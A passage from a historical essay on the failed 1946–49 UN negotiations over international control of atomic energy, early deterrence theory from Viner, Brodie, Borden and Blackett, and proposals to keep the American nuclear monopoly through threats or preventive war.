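Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order of the American plan. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned atomic weapons outright. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that week (Papers Past), signatories would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so only it would have had stocks to destroy.

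Gromyko also proposed two committees under the Security Council, one to organize the exchange of scientific information and the other to work on compliance with the agreement. He wanted to consider control measures only after the ban was in force, and he insisted on keeping the veto. He later said that the Soviet Union could not accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office.

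Critics objected at once that nobody would be able to tell whether states were obeying the ban. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) doubted that a prohibition alone would work. One precedent, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had banned the use of chemical weapons but let states keep them. Gromyko replied in August that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, that no inspection could guarantee peace, and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations (Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*). His argument was weakened by the fact that his own government was secretly building a bomb at the time.

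The Soviet public learned little about the American offer. The telegram *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* reported that on 21 June the Soviet press quoted most of Gromyko's speech and mentioned that six governments had approved Baruch's proposals, but had not yet described the proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians regard Gromyko's plan as propaganda, and perhaps also as a way to learn more about the American programme, and do not think Moscow expected the Americans to accept it.

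### The vote of December 1946

The commission's scientists made more progress than its diplomats. Its Scientific and Technical Committee studied whether control was feasible and reported in the autumn of 1946, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a Congressional Research Service study. The committee found nothing in the known science to suggest that effective control was technically impossible, but it had not asked whether governments would accept what such control required.

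Soviet diplomats were uneasy about their position, according to the correspondence described in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center). On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrentii Beria, who was in charge of the bomb project. He complained that the Soviet "passive defense" made the country seem opposed to any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 29 October Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly as a device for preserving the American monopoly. On 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, because the Americans were exploiting the Soviet silence on control. Stalin agreed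 two days later and specified that atomic inspection should be permanent, unlike inspection of general arms reductions.

Holloway infers that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but he does not think this means they wanted an agreement. The cables deal with how to answer criticism and what to propose in public. Inspection bodies under the Security Council would also have worked within a system where Moscow kept its veto.

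On 5 December Baruch proposed a set of findings for the commission's report to the Security Council. Gromyko relayed the draft report to Moscow by telegram two weeks later (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946). According to the draft, a treaty banning the weapons was essential to any control system but could not by itself ensure peaceful use or protect states that complied. The United Nations' *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet delegate told a working committee on 27 December that he had not taken part in discussing the draft. The commission approved the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Moscow's consent, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

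### The inspection proposals of 1947 and the end of the commission

The Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. On 11 June Gromyko finally explained what control his government would accept. *Time* called his proposal a new plan cut from old cloth, which was unfair on inspection. The Soviet Union now proposed an international control commission that would regularly inspect mines and plants and could carry out special investigations if it suspected a violation. Nations would still own the plants, and the ban on weapons would still come first.

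| | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Control system, beginning with a survey of uranium and thorium | Ban on atomic weapons | Ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposal after control is working | Destruction within three months | Destruction under the ban |
| Owner of dangerous plants | Authority | Nations | Nations |
| Inspection | Continuous, by the Authority's staff | For later discussion | Regular visits, and special investigations on suspicion |
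| Punishment | Penalties set in advance | National laws, and Security Council action | Security Council action |
| Veto over punishment | No | Yes | Yes |

The Soviet proposals of 1947 resemble the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency later carried out in state-owned plants. Barnard and colleagues had rejected that approach in 1946, and the commission's majority rejected it again in the spring of 1948, because regular visits to known plants would not reveal secret ones. Special investigations would help only if inspectors had grounds for suspicion and could go where they needed to.

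The commission sent its second report to the Security Council in September 1947 and its third in May 1948, when the negotiators admitted they had reached a stalemate. In June the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution that would have approved the commission's work. The majority also considered quotas, under which each country would have a fixed share of atomic production. A directive of November 1948, which Holloway discusses, told the Soviet delegation that quotas were useless without a ban on the weapons. According to Wu, the General Assembly pressed for the talks to continue, but they stopped in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet test.

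By 1951 both sides were making wider proposals. A declassified American chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, describes a plan by the United States, Britain and France for states to disclose and verify all their armed forces, including atomic weapons, in stages. The Soviet Union rejected it on 16 November 1951. On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly created a Disarmament Commission to replace the Atomic Energy Commission. The next day the Soviet delegation proposed that the ban on atomic weapons and strict international control take effect at the same time, but it did not want the control body to interfere in the domestic affairs of states. Moscow had conceded more on the order of the steps than on access to its territory.

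### Who gives up what first

Any plan had to go from one state having bombs to none having them, and each step would help one side more than the other. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, describes an impasse in which the Americans would reduce their stockpile only after each stage of control was working, while the Soviets wanted nuclear weapons banned before serious negotiation on anything else.

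If the talks had succeeded on Baruch's terms and the first stage had been a survey of uranium and thorium, foreign geologists would have learned where the Soviet Union could mine ore, and probably a good deal about its industry and transport. If the United States had then left the agreement, it would have kept all its bombs and plants and gained a better list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could abandon the agreement halfway through and lose very little. Under Gromyko's plan, the Soviet Union could likewise have waited for the Americans to destroy their bombs and then obstructed control while its own project continued. The Americans could still have built more bombs at Oak Ridge and Hanford, but they would not have known how much time they had.

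Wallace thought the order of steps in the American plan was unreasonable. In his letter he wrote that Moscow had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had a stockpile, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to "reveal her only two cards immediately", after which the Americans would decide whether to continue.

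Baruch's defenders could reply that he had promised to dispose of the bombs under a treaty, and that negotiators could have written a timetable into it. A timetable would have answered part of Wallace's complaint, since the United States would have had to break the treaty openly to keep its bombs. The State Department had already proposed a looser sequence in the plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945, which would have allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes left out key passages on the stages and had to restore them after Truman objected.

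However, a timetable could not make the exchanges equal. A state that destroyed its bombs could build more, but one that revealed the location of its mines could not make them secret again. The two governments could have reduced the problem by taking small steps at the same time, but they would have had to agree on how much each step was worth. They could not agree on this in 1946, partly because the Americans expected their monopoly to last for years and Stalin was working to end it soon.

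### The least inspection needed and the most a state can bear

Even a fair timetable would have left open how much foreign inspectors could see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, studied this problem with a mathematical model of two states. One state may secretly arm, and the other may respond by arming too or by going to war. They can avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but the agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, and the inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain by attacking. An agreement is possible only if the least inspection one side needs is no more than the most the other can safely allow.

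An example with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Suppose that a secret Soviet plant could be at any of 100 sites, each equally likely. If inspectors visit 60 of them, they have a 60 percent chance of finding the plant. Suppose also that the Soviet government gains 3 points if the plant stays hidden and loses 1 point if it is found. At 60 visits, the expected gain from cheating is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points and the expected loss is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 points, so the Soviet government has a reason to cheat. At 75 visits, the expected gain and loss are both 0.75 points, so cheating no longer brings a net gain. The United States therefore needs at least 75 visits.

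But each visit also shows American planners a potential target. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 points to the United States, and a surprise attack is worth one point for every site its inspectors have seen. After more than 50 visits, an attack is worth more than the agreement, so the Soviet government cannot safely allow more than 50. Since the United States needs at least 75, there is no agreement that both can accept, even if both would be better off without an arms race.

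Heavier punishment would help in this example. If the Soviet government lost 3 points on discovery instead of 1, cheating would stop being worthwhile at 50 visits and an agreement would just be possible. Baruch therefore had a reasonable case for strong penalties, if Soviet leaders believed someone would impose them. But a penalty that includes atomic attack also gives a state more reason to hide its targets, so it may reduce how much inspection that state can tolerate.

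Several features of the 1946 talks made the gap wide. Coe and Vaynman point out that a total ban needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. The gap is also wider in closed states, where the government owns the factories and hides its military and economic weaknesses from foreigners and its own people. A uranium survey in the Soviet Union could have exposed these weaknesses too.

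Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, inspectors would not have had to judge intentions, but the Authority's geologists and engineers would have worked inside the Soviet Union for years. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy by reporting only whether a state was complying, if both sides trusted it. An international Authority might have played this role, but Moscow had little reason to expect that it would, because ten of the twelve governments on the commission had voted for the American proposals.

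Coe and Vaynman do not test their theory on the 1946 talks. Their Cold War evidence begins with a 1951 CIA report, which warned that more thorough inspection would reveal more Soviet concealment but also more American secrets. In 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles after the Americans dropped their demand for inspections at any time and place. They asked instead for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of others. Negotiators can therefore reach agreement when they find less intrusive ways to check. In 1946 nobody had a comparable method for finding a hidden plutonium reactor in the Soviet Union.

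### Whether agreement was possible

The model assumes that both governments would rather have a reliable agreement than an arms race, but Stalin may not have wanted an agreement. Holloway notes that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb, and that he also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on Campbell Craig, Sergey Radchenko and other historians, add that Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race, as he thought he could catch up or make up for American bombs with larger conventional forces. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

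The Soviet decision of August 1945 does not settle whether Stalin would have accepted a better offer. A government without a bomb might start a project to protect itself in case diplomacy failed, or to have something to trade, and the United States also kept making bombs during the talks. Gromyko's memory after four decades is useful but weak evidence. The Soviet attitude to inspectors is better evidence, because every plan that could have satisfied the Americans required extensive foreign access. Craig and Radchenko's work supports the view that Soviet leaders saw such access as a fundamental danger, and the Soviet proposals of January 1952 still limited what a control body could do inside a country.

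Many American officials were not eager for an agreement either. The United States had reduced its army after the war, and these officials saw the bomb as a defence against a Soviet invasion of Europe. Others expected it to give them diplomatic leverage. Williams quotes Baruch as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". In July 1946, while the commission was discussing his plan, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda.

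Some historians therefore blame Baruch's terms. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy", though they mention kinder explanations, such as vanity and a wish to protect the United States if the Soviets broke their word. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. Oppenheimer also thought that Washington should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level. Wu faults American officials for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

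These criticisms are fair, but they do not show that the original report would have succeeded. Even without the veto clause and the talk of punishment, the Soviet government would have had to accept foreign ownership, a survey of its territory and the late surrender of American bombs, all of which were in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. A milder and more private offer would still have had a smaller benefit, which Bohr had pointed out in 1944. Stalin's answer would have shown more clearly whether he wanted an agreement, whereas Baruch's terms gave him good grounds to refuse whether or not he wanted one.

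Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. They list the problem of stages, the conflict between monitoring and security, weak support in both capitals, growing hostility over Europe and Iran, and confused policymaking. They doubt that better-informed or better-organized diplomacy would have changed the result. They also admit that they know much less about the Soviet side than the American one, and that these causes reinforced one another. Removing one cause might therefore have weakened several others, so failure may have been less certain than the long list suggests. Still, the Soviet refusal of access was probably enough on its own, because it began before Baruch's speech and outlasted his plan.

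Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances might have produced an agreement. The Soviet Union could have accepted a junior position in the world, perhaps under Stalin's successors if he had died in the autumn of 1945, as the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated. The two powers could have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, or roughly equal conventional and nuclear forces, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. Their leaders could have cared far more about the dangers of an arms race decades ahead. The United States could also have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats, as some Americans were already proposing. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even a signed agreement might have collapsed quickly, because monitoring was difficult in practice and a political change on either side could have led a government to withdraw.

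## The early case for relying on retaliation: Viner and Brodie, 1945–46

While officials in Washington were drafting plans for international control, two American academics were working out how states might deter one another without it. Jacob Viner, an economist at the University of Chicago, addressed the American Philosophical Society in November 1945, the month of the Agreed Declaration. Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale, turned from studying sea power to studying the bomb within days of Hiroshima, according to *Brodie and the Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In a passage reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, Brodie recalled that he discussed the subject with Viner and first made his own argument in a Yale occasional paper in 1945. The longer version appeared in a book in 1946.

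### Viner on striking first

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb thought it favoured whoever struck first. If nobody could stop the bombers, the first country to send them would apparently win. Oppenheimer wrote in November 1945 that atomic bombs were weapons "of aggression, of surprise, and of terror", and his paper *Atomic Weapons* (Oppenheimer, 1946) appeared in the same issue of the society's journal as Viner's address.

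Viner agreed with much of this. The abstract of his address, *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*, which the society reprinted in 2024, mentions vulnerable cities and the difficulty of defending them. But he doubted that an attacker would gain much, because atomic bombs were poor weapons against other atomic bombs. A Stanford class presentation on the address reports that he did not expect countries to keep their bombs in one place. A country that had lost its cities could therefore still launch the bombs it had stored elsewhere, and the attacker would soon lose its own cities.

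Brodie credited Viner with first suggesting that surprise might matter less than people assumed, and gave a military reason for this in a draft of his own work. An army that advances by surprise forces its opponent to fight at a time and place the attacker chooses, but the victim of a bombing raid can hit back wherever it likes, as long as its bombs and aircraft survive.

Viner also thought that a small country able to make atomic bombs would regain some influence in power politics. Brodie thought this unlikely, because a great power sure to overrun a small neighbour could threaten reprisals during the occupation. He expected most small states to submit, as Denmark had done in the Second World War. If Brodie was right, retaliation would protect only the great powers, and other states would need a promise of protection from one of them.

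### No defence, and a limit to useful numbers

Brodie edited *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a book by five scholars at the Yale Institute of International Studies. In the first chapter he set out eight claims about the atomic bomb. He estimated that one to ten bombs would destroy any city in the world, with ten of the Nagasaki type enough for New York, and argued that no defence could be good enough. On 28 August 1944, London's best day against the V-1 flying bomb, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached. If the other four had been atomic bombs, the defence would still have failed to protect the city.

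Distance gave little protection either. A bomber that could fly 6,000 miles nonstop had an effective range of less than 1,500 miles with ordinary bombs, because it had to carry a heavy load and return. A single atomic bomb was light and destructive enough to justify sending the aircraft one way. Brodie pointed out that a B-29 had flown about 8,200 miles from Guam to Washington in November 1945.

He then worked out how many bombs a country could use. If 500 bombs on target would practically eliminate an enemy's industry, a country with 5,000 could lose nine out of every ten before they reached their targets and still succeed. But the United States had 92 cities of 100,000 people or more, with about 29 percent of its population, and once an attacker had destroyed them, each further bomb would achieve much less. So if 2,000 bombs were enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, it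 would matter little that one side had 6,000 and the other only 2,000.

Brodie did not expect governments to stop building bombs at the useful number. Nobody could calculate it in advance, and leaders would want whatever political advantage a larger stockpile seemed to give them.

### Averting war

In the second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie argued that Oppenheimer's view of the bomb was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. Otherwise, even a victorious country would suffer far more destruction than any defeated country in history, and no victory would be worth that. The American military establishment had existed to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

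Brodie argued that retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. In his draft of February 1946 he wrote that a good chance of it was enough, provided that the chance was evident. In the published chapter he dropped the proviso and wrote that belief in a good chance was enough. A country could then deter an attack with a force weaker than its rival supposed, but a strong force would not deter a rival that thought it weak.

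He did not think the bomb made war impossible. Great powers might still attack weak neighbours, and a leader might use the fear of atomic war for blackmail, as Hitler had used the fear of ordinary war in the 1930s. A series of such gains could end in a war that nobody could avoid. Once great powers were fighting, each might use its bombs first for fear that the other was about to. Brodie also conceded that retaliation might not deter a madman, though he hoped it would deter the generals who served him.

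### The conditions

The argument depended on a secure second-strike capability, which no country had in 1946. Brodie looked for the situations in which an attacker would least fear retaliation and proposed a remedy for most of them.

| What an attacker might hope for | What Brodie proposed |
|---|---|
| To destroy the retaliatory force | Spread bombs and their carriers over many large, distant reservations, underground where possible |
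| To kill the leaders or cut their communications | Give the force its own communications, and let its commander act once he is certain that atomic bombs are hitting the country |
| To cut off supplies by destroying cities | Store finished weapons far from cities, and move out the few industries that atomic war needs at once |
| To seize the launching sites with troops | Keep trained reserves that can mobilize immediately |
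| To be the only country with bombs, by secretly breaking a control agreement | Insist on safeguards that are practically 100 percent effective |

An example with invented numbers shows why he wanted so many reservations. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each base where a country keeps its bombs. If all the bombs are at one base, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. With ten bases the chance is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, and a reckless government might take that risk. With forty bases the chance falls to about 1.5 percent, and the attacker needs four times as many bombs as for ten.

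Franck and colleagues had thought that, without an international agreement, the only protection was to scatter industry and population. Brodie thought that scattering whole cities would waste money. Planners had proposed rebuilding cities as long ribbons, at a cost that some put at 300 billion dollars. But if one bomb could destroy a city three miles square, three could destroy the same city laid out nine miles long and one mile wide, and the two extra bombs would cost the attacker very little. Protecting the means of retaliation was much cheaper.

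One of his remedies carried a risk that he did not discuss. A commander who had lost contact with his government would have to decide alone whether atomic bombs were falling, and if he wrongly decided that they were, he would start the war his force existed to prevent.

### Borden and attacks on forces

Brodie assumed that attackers would aim at cities. He expected bombs to be scarce for fifteen or twenty years and thought them too powerful to waste on small or scattered targets. He also doubted that bombing could put launching sites out of action, because thousands of tons of bombs had failed to silence the German V-1 and V-2 sites. He therefore worried more that enemy troops would land and capture the launching sites.

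In *There Will Be No Time* (November 1946), William Borden, who had flown bombers during the war, disagreed about what to target. According to Kirkus Reviews (1946), he mainly argued that cities and industries no longer mattered much in an atomic war, and that victory would depend on eliminating the enemy's forces and stockpiles. Strategists later called this kind of attack counterforce.

Borden better understood what an attacker would want. A government that fears retaliation has every reason to use its first bombs on the aircraft and stockpiles that could retaliate, which makes larger numbers useful again. In Brodie's example, the side with 6,000 bombs could keep 2,000 for cities and aim the other 4,000 at its rival's bases. Brodie's claim that superior numbers stop mattering is therefore true only when the weaker side's force can survive such an attack.

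In 1946, however, nobody could have carried out Borden's attack. The United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union none, and an attacker would have needed to know where its enemy's bombs were. Borden wanted an extensive espionage service and a navy that could disperse American forces. His idea returned in the early 1960s, when President Kennedy's administration considered a counterforce strategy that spared cities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*. By then both sides had enough weapons for this to be a practical question.

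### Blackett and the number of bombs

The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett doubted that a modest number of bombs could decide a war. He published *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* in Britain in 1948, and it appeared in America in 1949 as *Fear, War and the Bomb*, as Blackett (1962) recalls in *Studies of War*. He believed that decisive results against the Soviet Union would take thousands of atomic bombs. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter who had won a Pulitzer Prize for his articles on the bomb, thought fifty would be enough. Torrey (1949), in *Letters on Blackett's book*, called this range astonishing and complained that reviewers had hurried past Blackett's use of the American government's survey of wartime bombing.

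Distance was part of the military case. J. B. S. Haldane, a British biologist who reviewed the book enthusiastically, explained that bombers attacking the Soviet Union or the middle of the United States would have to cross hundreds of miles of territory where radar could detect them and fighters could attack them. He thought the bomb could still be decisive against Britain, which was small and crowded. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, strongly challenged Blackett's claims in the Daily Telegraph, according to *The Atomic Bomb in War*, a news report of December 1948.

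Blackett was probably right about the arsenals of the time. The United States had fifty bombs in 1948, the same number Laurence gave, and the Soviet Union had recently survived an invasion that destroyed many of its cities. Brodie's figures were closer to Blackett's than to Laurence's, since he expected an atomic war to open with hundreds of bombs, and more likely thousands. But Brodie was writing about a future in which both sides had large stockpiles, and Blackett's objection applied mainly to the years before that.

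Blackett also asked whether bombs would defeat a country, whereas Brodie asked whether the prospect of being bombed would outweigh what a country hoped to gain by attacking. A government might decide against a war that it expected to survive. Brodie had no evidence of how much damage would be enough to deter Stalin, so any estimate was a guess.

Blackett's view changed as the arsenals grew. The Spectator (1956) reported that he now thought global war very unlikely, because both sides had the weapons and the means to deliver them, and each feared the other's retaliation.

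### Retaliation alongside international control

None of the Yale authors presented retaliation as a complete substitute for an agreement. Brodie did not much mind whether national or international forces guaranteed retaliation, and he warned that American defence policy should not spoil real chances of a worthwhile agreement. He became a little more hopeful while revising the book. In February 1946 he wrote that international organization might seem "pitifully inadequate" to control bomb production. After officials and the public received the Acheson–Lilienthal report well, he wrote that it was too early to predict this.

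However, he doubted that control would survive the start of a major war. He foresaw the race to rearm that Schelling later analysed, and concluded that a war was more likely to be fought without atomic weapons if both sides started with plenty of bombs than if neither had any.

Frederick Dunn, the institute's director, made retaliation part of the control system. In his introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* he argued that the more completely states disarmed, the more a violator could gain by secretly building a few bombs. To remove that gain, he wanted the states that held bombs to stand ready to retaliate at once, so that a violator that started a war would lose its cities and, even if it won, would conquer only ruins. He called this "powerful medicine" and wanted inspection and patient diplomacy as well.

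Dunn's idea differed from both sides' proposals in the UN commission because states would keep some bombs ready under an agreed limit. But only the United States had bombs in 1946, so a limit agreed then would have had to either preserve the American monopoly or let the Soviet Union build its own bombs. Neither government was likely to accept the option that suited the other.

Brodie's colleague Arnold Wolfers expected the Soviet Union to keep working until it matched American atomic power, and Brodie saw little reason for Moscow to accept controls on production before it reached parity. If they were right, mutual deterrence would have to come before serious agreements on control. Washington and Moscow signed their main nuclear treaties only after both had large arsenals.

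Viner put his hopes in diplomacy among the great powers, although he thought that having two dominant powers was dangerous because each knew exactly who its rival was. The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948) described Blackett's book as essentially a defence of the Soviet position on control in the UN commission. It explained that the military argument supported this position because, if atomic bombs were not a wholly new order of weapon, they did not need a drastically new political system to control them.

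### What they foresaw and who read them

Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) judges that Brodie made some incorrect predictions but that nobody foresaw the nuclear future better. This is fair if it means he asked the right questions. He saw that the retaliatory force had to survive an attack, that an attacker's beliefs mattered as much as the facts, and that smaller wars might continue under the threat of a large one. He also noticed that an enemy could not plot a fleet at sea on a map, but he thought such a fleet would be only an extra precaution. Missile submarines later became the most secure part of the force.

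He was wrong about much of the technology. He thought it unlikely that a single bomb would become enormously more powerful, did not expect research to make the bomb much lighter, and thought rockets with a range of thousands of miles were far off. More powerful and lighter weapons on fast missiles made surprise attack more dangerous than he had supposed, so protecting the retaliatory force became much harder than digging shelters for bombers.

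The central claim, that fear of retaliation would prevent a great war, was still a conjecture. Brodie had no precedent for it. The best candidate was poison gas, which both sides had held back in the Second World War, but he rejected the comparison because ordinary explosives had been about as effective as gas. He also admitted that people's hatred of war in the 1930s had not prevented it. His reasons to expect restraint were good, but nobody could test them until two hostile states had the bomb.

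A surviving copy of the February draft is dated 25 March 1946 and marked as belonging to General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, but it does not show whether he agreed with it. Brodie complained in the book that he saw no public sign that military leaders had begun to think in terms of atomic war. The plans they drafted that spring still began with a prompt air offensive to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to make war. Borden had a more direct route into government, becoming staff director in 1949 of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American weapons programme for Congress.

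## Proposals to keep the monopoly by threat or preventive war

Brodie and Viner assumed that the Soviet Union would eventually have the bomb. Some Americans and Britons argued that the United States should use its monopoly, while it lasted, to stop other countries from making atomic weapons. This would also have been centralized security, with one state as the authority in place of a world agency. Some advocates thought a threat would be enough, while others wanted to bomb a rival's atomic plants or fight a preventive war, meaning a war begun to stop a rival from gaining a new capability.

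### Groves's memorandum

Groves told Stimson in April 1945 that the United States would be much safer, and peace more likely, if it kept its lead. In November, Bush and Groves considered what to do with American bombs while a control plan took effect, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. They assumed that the United States would keep making explosive material for the time being, partly because power plants could use it later.

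In January 1946 Groves set out a harder policy in a memorandum that opens the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a collection of official papers. He thought the United States needed either an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons or exclusive supremacy for itself and its dependable allies. Without an agreement, he argued, a realistic government would not let any country outside its firm alliances have such weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to make them before the country became a threat. He did not expect Americans to follow this advice, because he thought they were too idealistic.

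The policy depended on detecting a rival's work in time. Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, which would have left plenty of time to detect the work. But Soviet physicists started their first reactor in Moscow in December 1946, less than a year after he wrote, and the test of 1949 still surprised most American officials. He also did not address what the Soviet army might do after an attack on Soviet plants.

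The military historian Gentile found that the idea of striking first became widespread in American planning after the war, although leaders often expressed it cryptically because it conflicted with the ideal of never throwing the first blow. Military staffs plan for many wars that their governments never intend to start, so preparing for such an attack did not mean that the government had decided to make one.

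### Russell's ultimatum

The best-known advocate of threatening the Soviet Union was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. He had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but he was never against all wars and had supported the one against Hitler. According to Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, he thought that only a world government with its own modern armed force could secure peace, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to it.

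In October 1945 Russell listed the conditions under which a world government could justly go to war with a state that refused to join. Peaceful persuasion must have failed, the war had to be winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government had to be democratic, and the resulting system had to make wars less likely. In the House of Lords that November he still hoped that Moscow would accept international control if someone explained the case convincingly.

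By 1947 Russell wanted to give Russia an ultimatum. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) quotes a speech from that December in which he imagined a powerful alliance offering Russia membership and adding, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He thought Russia would probably give way. If it did not, he said in another speech at about the same time, only one side would have atomic bombs for the next year or two, and the war might be short enough to avoid utter ruin. Unlike Baruch, who had wanted to punish states that broke an agreement, Russell was prepared to attack a state for refusing to make one.

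He became less hopeful in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In March he proposed the threat again but offered no opinion on whether it would work. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected such a war to leave western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but still thought it worthwhile. In November, when a listener at Westminster School in London asked about Britain's chances in another war, Russell replied that if Russia's aggressive policy continued, the West could fight before Russia had the bomb and win fairly swiftly, fight afterwards and win amid frightful carnage, or submit. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear.

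Newspapers reported this as a call for war, which Russell denied. Nigel Lawson, a future British chancellor who heard the talk as a schoolboy, also remembered it as a call for war. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had forgotten the condition about Russian policy. In November 1950, Bone reports, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn Russell's statements on preventive war and declared them incompatible with his presidency of the club. In his Nobel lecture the next month, Russell joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks.

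Scholars still dispute what Russell advocated. Perkins distinguishes a plain call for war from an ultimatum, and an ultimatum expected to succeed from one expected to fail. He finds that Russell never publicly made a plain call for war, that until 1947 he proposed an ultimatum he expected to succeed, and that the letter to Marseille proposed one he expected to fail. Blitz prefers to call Russell's policy a conditional threat of war, because its purpose was to prevent war. In *Russell and Preventive War*, his reply to Blitz, Perkins objects that this wording makes the policy sound too mild, as if a Soviet refusal would bring only a threat.

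Perkins is right on this point. Russell said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Russell did hope to avoid a war, as Blitz says, but a government that adopted his policy would have had to be ready to start one.

### The argument for acting before the monopoly ended

Other writers wanted the United States to act while it was ahead. James Burnham, an American political theorist, argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that one power had to hold all atomic weapons and that it should be the United States, leading a federation of non-communist states. George Fielding Eliot, a military commentator, proposed an ultimatum on atomic weapons in *If Russia Strikes* (1949). The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly went further. According to Blitz, he is supposed to have said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask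 why not today. Blitz contrasts this with Russell's position because von Neumann named no condition that Moscow could meet to avoid the attack.

These writers could fairly claim that attempts at agreement had failed. By the middle of 1948 the UN commission had reached a stalemate, and the Soviet Union would probably have a bomb before long. If a war between the two powers was coming anyway, it would do far less harm while only one of them had atomic weapons.

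Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this argument could be. Suppose that a war during the monopoly would kill 20 million people, that a later war between two atomic powers would kill 200 million, and that an early victory would remove the later danger completely. Starting the early war would then kill fewer people on average if the chance of the later war was above 20/200, or 10 percent. An ultimatum would be easier to justify. If Moscow had a 70 percent chance of giving in, the expected number of deaths would be 0.3 × 20 = 6 million, which is lower than the expected number from waiting if the later war was more than 3 percent likely. Russell and many others in 1948 thought that a war was much more likely than that.

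But the answer is sensitive to the assumptions. If Soviet troops occupied western Europe and the early war killed 60 million people, the later war would have to be more than 30 percent likely to justify the early one. If there were also only a 20 percent chance that Moscow would yield to an ultimatum, the expected deaths from issuing one would be 0.8 × 60 = 48 million, and the threshold would be 24 percent.

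There was good reason to think Moscow might not yield. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion, warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down without losing prestige, even when it recognized that backing down was sensible. Blitz criticizes Russell for never answering this argument. Byrnes's failure in London in 1945 also suggested that Moscow might resist, although he had not threatened war.

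The calculation also depends on the assumption that success would end the danger. After an American victory, someone would still have had to govern or inspect a huge and hostile country, and to stop every other state that later tried to build a bomb. Albert Einstein, who like Russell wanted a world government, suggested inviting the Soviet Union to join and going ahead without it if it refused, in the hope that it would join later. His plan involved no threat, but it would have left Soviet atomic work outside any control while the Soviet Union stayed out.

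### NSC 68 and the arguments of 1950

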